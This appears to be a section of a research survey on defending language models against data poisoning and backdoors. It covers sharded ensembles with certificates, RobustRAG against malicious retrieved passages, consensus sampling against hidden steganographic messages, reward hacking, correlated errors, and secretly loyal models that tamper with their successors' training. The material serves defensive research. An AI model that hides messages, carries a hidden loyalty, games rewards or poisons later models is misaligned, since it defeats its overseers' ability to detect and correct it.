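The median of 249 is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to cause a different tool call. This is well above the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 in fine-tuning. But the ensemble picked the wrong tool for a third of the requests. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it isn't clear how much sharding reduced accuracy.

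The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another at 0.3 seconds each. With enough hardware to run them all at once, the time would fall to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would be the same. Running the adapters together on one processor could help, as it did for the 128 small adapters in the PAC-private system. Restricting the adapters to the last three layers makes the system up to 5.9 times faster, presumably because the models can share the computation in the earlier layers, but this also lowers the accuracy and the radius.

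Some of the near-unanimity in the votes probably comes from the pretrained base that all 500 models share, since training on 100 examples can change each model only a limited amount. This makes the agreement less reassuring. The certificates also don't cover the base, so they guarantee nothing against the pretraining attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

### 20 models trained on preferences

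In the second test, Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 shards and trained three small models on each. The table shows the share of prompts with a guarantee for the first token, which often determines whether a model refuses a request. To test validity, they used the first token of an unsafe response from the dataset as the harmful token.

| Guarantee for the first token | OLMo 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 1.5 4B |
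|---|---|---|---|
| Stable against 1 alteration | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Stable against 9 alterations | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Stable against 9, with a run-off vote | 62.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% |
| Harmful token impossible with 5 alterations | 99.1% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Harmful token impossible with 9 alterations | 54.8% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| The same, counted over batches of 100 prompts | 99.0% | 95.5% | 92.6% |

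Nine alterations is close to the limit for 20 votes, so plain voting withstands them only when the models agree almost unanimously. The run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading tokens, helps considerably, but the stable part of an answer is still short. With the run-off, it averaged about eight tokens against one alteration and about one token against nine. Harmful responses were easier to rule out, and the guarantee against nine alterations held for an average of eight or nine tokens of the unsafe text.

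The last row gives a collective guarantee that no single set of nine alterations can affect more than about 1% to 7% of the prompts in a batch, on average. For any one prompt, only the weaker guarantee in the row above applies.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. But the tests of the two methods also differed in the task, the base models and the number of shards, so they can't show that the training method caused the difference in security.

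### An attack that reached every shard

The certificates for the preference-trained models cover about nine altered records. Ghitu and Wicker also tried a far larger attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data. They inserted mentions of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the preferred responses and used the question "What do you think?" as the trigger. They then measured how much more often models trained on the poisoned data mentioned the subject in response to the trigger than models trained on clean data did.

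The ensemble did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the worst case, OLMo and Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against the single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. For Qwen and immigration, the success rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma was already fairly resistant, with success rates of at most 13.3% for a single model and 1.6% for the ensemble.

The certificate can't explain this. If the attacker poisons 10% of the data and the developer splits it at random, about 10% of every shard is poisoned, so in the worst case the attacker controls all 20 votes.

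Voting might still help if each poisoned model misbehaves only some of the time. How much it helps depends on whether the behavior is determined once per answer or at each token. If it is determined once per answer, and each of 20 models independently has a 48.9% chance of mentioning Tesla, a majority would mention it about 37% of the time, so voting would achieve little. If each model instead has a 0.7% chance of mentioning Tesla at each of 100 tokens, it would do so in about half of its answers. But 11 of the 20 models would almost never produce the word at the same token, so voting alone could block nearly the whole attack.

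The other possible explanation is weaker training. To keep the total computation equal, the researchers trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250. Each shard model also had a twentieth as many different poisoned examples to learn from. The learning rate was still rising to its full value during the first 100 steps of every run, which made up 40% of each shard model's training. The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues show that gentler training alone can make a given amount of poison much less effective. Wang and Feizi's image experiments also suggest that the amount of poison per shard matters, since with enough poisoned images the attack succeeded against 16 shards almost as often as against one model.

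Testing one shard model alone would be the simplest way to separate the two explanations. If it mentioned Tesla nearly as often as the single model did, the vote would explain the lower rate. If it mentioned Tesla in only 6% of answers, the vote would have added almost nothing. Training every shard model for 5,000 steps would also help. Ghitu and Wicker report neither test. They also don't compare how well the two systems learned the legitimate preferences, and models that learned less of the poison may have learned less of everything.

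*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) provides similar practical evidence for text classifiers. It compared several defenses against backdoors and found that a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation worked best.

### Splitting words or retrieved passages

An attacker may poison hundreds of documents to plant a backdoor, but those documents usually all contain the same trigger. Counting altered records therefore makes a backdoor look harder to defend against than it is. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the shared trigger to protect text classifiers by splitting up the words instead of the records.

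TextGuard hashes every word to one of a few groups and splits each training text into one fragment per group, all with the original label. It trains one model on each group's fragments. At run time, it splits the new text in the same way, gives each model its fragment and takes a majority vote. Since a given word always goes to the same group, a one-word trigger can affect only one model, however many records contain it. As usual, the certificate is based on the vote margin, but it counts trigger words. Three groups can be enough to defend against a one-word trigger, and seven against a three-word trigger.

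The models classify incomplete texts, with the words sorted into a fixed order so that an attacker can't use word order as a trigger. This can work for deciding whether a film review is positive, but a model could hardly learn to write from such fragments. The guarantee also covers only the trigger, so any wrong labels the attacker attached to the poisoned texts still influence every model. Against one attack on film reviews that left the labels correct, a version of TextGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 17.5%. The rate stayed above 90% with the other practical defenses tested.

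The same vote can protect a model from bad documents that it reads while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, so one malicious web page can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which needs no extra training. It has the same model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers.

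A plain vote works badly here because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and asks the model to write a final answer from the common ones. A second version adds up the next-token probabilities the model computes from each passage separately. For longer texts, if no token has a clear lead, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

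In one test on current events, with one malicious passage among the ten, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. In practical tests, malicious instructions hidden in a passage succeeded 66% to 100% of the time against ordinary retrieval and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. More recent work, such as *PRA-RAG* (2026), instead combines information from several small, overlapping samples of the retrieved passages.

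These certificates are less useful to an operator than the ones for training data. Xiang and colleagues compute them by starting from passages they know to be clean and comparing the possible outputs with a known correct answer. This measures how robust the system is on a test set, but users can't use it to decide whether to trust the answer to a new question. The method also requires more passages with the right answer than malicious ones.

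## 2025 to 2026: agreement between models as a check on unwanted behavior

The certificates for generated text assume a limit on how many records an attacker altered. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead assume a limit on how many models are unsafe. Their method, consensus sampling, combines $k$ models, at least $s$ of which are safe, without requiring anyone to know which ones are safe or what went wrong with the others. The models can come from separate shards of one company's data or from different companies.

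Kalai and colleagues mainly address harm that nobody can find by examining the output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Researchers have proved that no inspector can reliably detect some versions of both from the output alone. The models' probabilities can still reveal such harm, because a model hiding a message gives its chosen output a far higher probability than honest models do.

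### Accepting what several models would write

Consensus sampling extends the two-shard minimum rule for copyrighted text to larger groups of models:

1. The system picks one of the $k$ models at random and has it write a complete answer $y$.
2. It computes the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sorts these from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y)$ to $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. It accepts the answer with probability

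$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After $R$ rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe, and they assign an answer probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 in a million. The two smallest average 2.5 in a million and all three average 3 in a million, so the system accepts the answer 83% of the time (2.5 divided by 3). Now suppose the third model is hiding a message and assigns its own answer a probability of 50%, while the others assign it 1 and 2 in a million. The two smallest average 1.5 in a million, but all three average about 17%, so the system accepts this answer only about nine times in a million.

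The proof takes one multiplication. In each try, the system proposes $y$ with a probability equal to the average over all $k$ models, which is also the bottom of the fraction in step 3. The two cancel, so the chance of releasing $y$ in one try is the average of its $s$ smallest probabilities. An unsafe model can't push that above the average of the $s$ safe models. Call a model's chance of writing something from a set $U$ of harmful outputs its risk, and let $\mu(U)$ be the average risk of the safest $s$ models. Over $R$ tries, the system's own risk $q(U)$ is at most $R$ times that average:

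$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U)$$

This limit holds for every set of outputs, so developers don't have to define harm in advance. If the two safest models each write a certain security flaw once in a million answers, a system with four tries writes it at most four times in a million. If they each write it in 10% of answers, the limit is 40%, which is a weak guarantee.

The method also limits how much an unsafe model can communicate through the answers. Kalai and colleagues show that the system behaves exactly as if the safe models had written $R$ candidates and the unsafe models had only influenced which one, if any, to release. This choice among $R+1$ options can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 2.3 bits when $R=4$. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so with $R=4$ the total allowed over 29 prompts is enough to encode a 20-digit number.

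Developers have to choose $s$ without knowing how many models are safe. A lower $s$ tolerates more unsafe models but makes the system abstain more often. With $s=1$, a single bad model could make the system abstain on everything. With $s=k$, the system accepts every answer, which is the same as picking a model at random.

Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them.

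### How often the system abstains

If $Z$ is the chance that one try produces an answer, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. To bound $Z$, Kalai and colleagues use the overlap of the safe models, $\Delta$, which adds up the smallest probability that any of them gives to each possible output. When more than half the models are safe, the system abstains with probability at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R$$

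If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, this limit is $0.9^R$. Four tries could still leave 66% of prompts without an answer. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 29 tries, and the bound on risk is then 29 times the safe models' average.

The guarantee is much weaker for long answers. In the earlier example of two similar models whose shared probability shrinks by at least 1% per token, the overlap was at most 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. The formula would then guarantee an abstention rate below 5% only with about 139,000 tries, and the risk bound would grow in proportion to the number of tries. Kalai and colleagues point out that good models may do better than such calculations suggest, because a model that reads the first half of a text tends to continue in the same style, even if it would have started the text differently.

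Kalai and colleagues prove that any other acceptance rule that abstains no more often has a higher worst-case risk. The only way to reduce both abstention and worst-case risk is to make the safe models overlap more.

Short answers from a limited set, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or a person's name, overlap much more than free text. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, less capable model write the text from short hints that the large models supply. The small model is unlikely to hide messages by itself, and using it for every answer keeps the wording similar. The large models could then check the answer's quality. Kalai and colleagues leave most of this to future work.

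### Hidden messages in images

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm." Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. The images looked normal, yet a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 images that contained one.

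| Method | Abstained | Released a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 try | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 tries | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 tries | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 tries | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for each 0% result extends up to 12%. The 33% comes from the experiment's design, in which one source in three was unsafe, and was not measured.

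The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the theory then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one to four tries. The measured rates are all somewhat lower but within the margin of error. The expected number of abstentions with four tries is about two in 30 prompts, so the measured zero was partly luck. Models trained on separate shards would overlap less and abstain more.

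The adversary was also very easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. Very short messages are harder to stop, because safe models produce them by accident. For example, if the secret is a single bit, half of ordinary outputs already contain it.

### Answering instead of abstaining

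A system that often refuses to answer isn't much use for ordinary work, so *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers. It runs the same $R$ tries but keeps the rejected candidates. If every try fails, it takes the few candidates that came closest to acceptance, adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities that the models assign to each, and releases the candidate with the largest sum. One variant randomly chooses between abstaining and using this fallback.

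The fallback adds a second term to the risk bound:

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \mu(U) + (1-Z)^R \cdot \rho(U)$$

Here $\rho(U)$ is the chance that a fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as $R$ grows, but it shrinks slowly when the models overlap little. With four tries that each succeed 10% of the time, 66% of answers come from the fallback, and the proof doesn't limit how many of those are harmful.

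This could go wrong in the image test. With two tries, both candidates go to the fallback, which picks the steganographic image whenever it is one of them, because that image's own source gives it a probability of 1. By this calculation, the system would release a hidden number on about 22% of prompts with two tries and about 4% with four, compared with 33% for picking a source at random.

The paper's experiments simulated safe and unsafe models by altering the output distributions of three Qwen models. It reports that Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an answer from a safe model 77% of the time on average, compared with 13% for consensus sampling. That measure counts every abstention as a failure. Subtracting abstentions and safe answers from the total leaves the answers that came from unsafe models:

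| Setting | Consensus sampling: abstained | Consensus sampling: unsafe model's answer | Reliable version: unsafe model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Half the models unsafe | 73% | 12% | 19% |
| Unsafe models work together | 83% | 16% | 32% |

The reliable version gave many more usable answers, but it released 1.6 to 2.2 times as many answers from unsafe models. That trade-off may be acceptable for a homework helper, but probably not for a system that writes security software.

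### Which failures separate data can keep apart

Voting and consensus sampling both depend on enough of the models being safe at the same time. Suppose each of 50 models has a 10% chance of learning an unwanted behavior. If the chances are independent, the probability that a majority learns it is less than one in a trillion. If a single cause gives the behavior to all of the models or to none, that probability is 10%, and adding more models won't reduce it.

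Training on disjoint data separates only some causes:

| Cause of the behavior | Models affected | Does separate data help? |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor planted with a few documents | Those whose shards contain enough of them | Yes |
| Unlucky starting weights or data order | Each model separately | Little, since different random seeds are enough |
| A fault in a shared base model | All | No |
| A training objective that rewards the behavior | All | No |
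| Text that is common across the web | All | No |

A random split gives every shard roughly the same mixture of text. If people who rate answers tend to prefer flattery, models trained on different shards of their ratings will all learn to flatter, so they will agree with each other.

The certificates for poisoned data remain valid in this case because they do not require the models to make independent mistakes. Independence matters when a developer wants to claim more than the certificate proves, for example that an answer is safe because 48 of 50 models gave it.

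### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Experiments with reward models show the difference between random and shared errors. A reward model scores answers in place of human raters, and developers train a language model to get high scores. The language model often learns to give bad answers that score well, which is called reward hacking. Combining several reward models should help if they make different mistakes.

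In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same base model, changing only the random seed. They gave every reward model all the data because training on less makes the models worse. They used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgment. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five models' scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they used these scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, reward hacking practically disappeared. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

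Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with data from human raters. They pretrained five base models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Combining reward models from five different base models worked better than combining five from the same one. In one test on summaries, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a base model and to 90% with one that used separate base models.

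The separately pretrained models are fairly similar to models trained on random shards. None of the pretraining runs covered the whole corpus, so each base model saw a different sample of the same web text, although the samples could overlap. The models still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

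The likely reason is that training pushes the language model toward answers unlike any that the raters saw. The reward models all have to extrapolate to score these answers, and they err in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related theorem, which implies that if the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, a larger ensemble converges on the behavior that the biased average rewards.

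Eisenstein and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which another team trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of a preference dataset. The other team used one to train the language model and the other to check the result. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this made them too alike, so the check may have understated the reward hacking.

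### How often language models are wrong together

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

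Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a group provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

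The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, 50 models would be equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

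The average correlation between pairs of models can still miss cases where every model fails, which matter most for a vote. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. No vote among these models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

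*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these studies tested models trained on disjoint data. Commercial models probably train on much of the same web text, so shard models might share fewer errors than they do. But random shards are samples from the same source, and Li and colleagues suspected that their models trained on random splits made many of the same mistakes.

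Even a real reduction in correlation may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, this happens with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

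If two models each accept false claims 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues saw about that drop in correlation when they applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activations and paired models from different families instead of the same one. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another, because the models' accuracy mattered as much as their correlation.

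Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The developer of a sharded ensemble could run the same test on its shard models. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as a correct answer. Finding few shared errors this way therefore doesn't show that the models are independent.

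### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to covertly serve a particular person or organization while seeming to work normally. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note from January 2026, warns that such a model could become extremely dangerous once AI systems do most AI research. It could tamper with the training of later models to give them the same loyalty, and those models could eventually help that person or organization seize power. The loyalty might be active all the time, or only after someone enters a password.

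The note recommends three protections, none of which is partitioned training. Companies should keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, which would let them filter out poison and investigate suspicious records. They should also audit finished models for hidden goals and make it impossible to swap a deployed model for a different one. According to the note, leading companies probably do only the audits now.

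Partitioning could help because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the poison. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. A filter would probably let such data through, but partitioning would still confine them to the models whose shards contained them. If the company has tracked where its data came from, it could also put all of a supplier's records in the same shard, so that a compromised supplier could control only one vote.

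The amount of poison matters too. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a limited secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The training set had about 60,000 conversations, many of them teaching the model when not to act. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the intended situations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase reached 100% with fewer than 900 examples. Audits that only questioned the models mostly failed to find the loyalty, particularly when the auditors didn't know whom it favored.

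If each shard model needed as many examples as these models did, controlling 26 of 50 shards would take about 23,000 examples for the simple backdoor and 1.6 million for the loyalty. That much poison would be easier to notice. When Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how suspicious random samples of the training data looked, poisoned conversations were among the most suspicious even when they made up only about 3% of the data. The estimates of 23,000 and 1.6 million are rough, since a more skilled attacker might need far fewer examples.

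Auditors could also compare the separate models' answers. One idea in Forethought's note is to distill a smaller model from data that don't contain the password, then watch for inputs on which the two models' answers suddenly diverge. An ensemble would provide such comparisons without extra training. If a password changed the behavior of three shard models out of 50, the other 47 would still answer normally, and the company could investigate the difference.

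A loyal minority could still do some harm. Five loyal models out of 50 can reverse any vote with a margin below ten, and generating text involves many close votes between equally good words. By swinging those votes, the loyal models could hide a message or tilt the wording in someone's favor. Consensus sampling limits this for each answer, but it would often abstain on long ones.

### When the attacker runs the pipeline

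All these benefits assume that the attacker can add records but can't change the rest of the system. Forethought's note also considers attacks by company employees and by misaligned AI systems. An insider who controls the training pipeline can put poison in every shard, change the rule that assigns records, or tamper with the base model before the split. They could instead alter the program that counts the votes, or replace the whole ensemble with their own model. A certificate computed afterward might still look valid, because it relies on the company's description of how it trained the models.

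Splitting the data would protect against insiders only if the company also split their access. Different people would have to control different shards, with none of them able to change the base model, the assignment rule or the vote count alone. The company would still need the data records, audits and protection against swapped models that the note recommends, partly to check that the shards were separate.

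The same applies to AI systems that help build their successors. If one secretly loyal model writes the training code for all 50 shards, it can pass its loyalty to every one of them, and the resulting models will agree.
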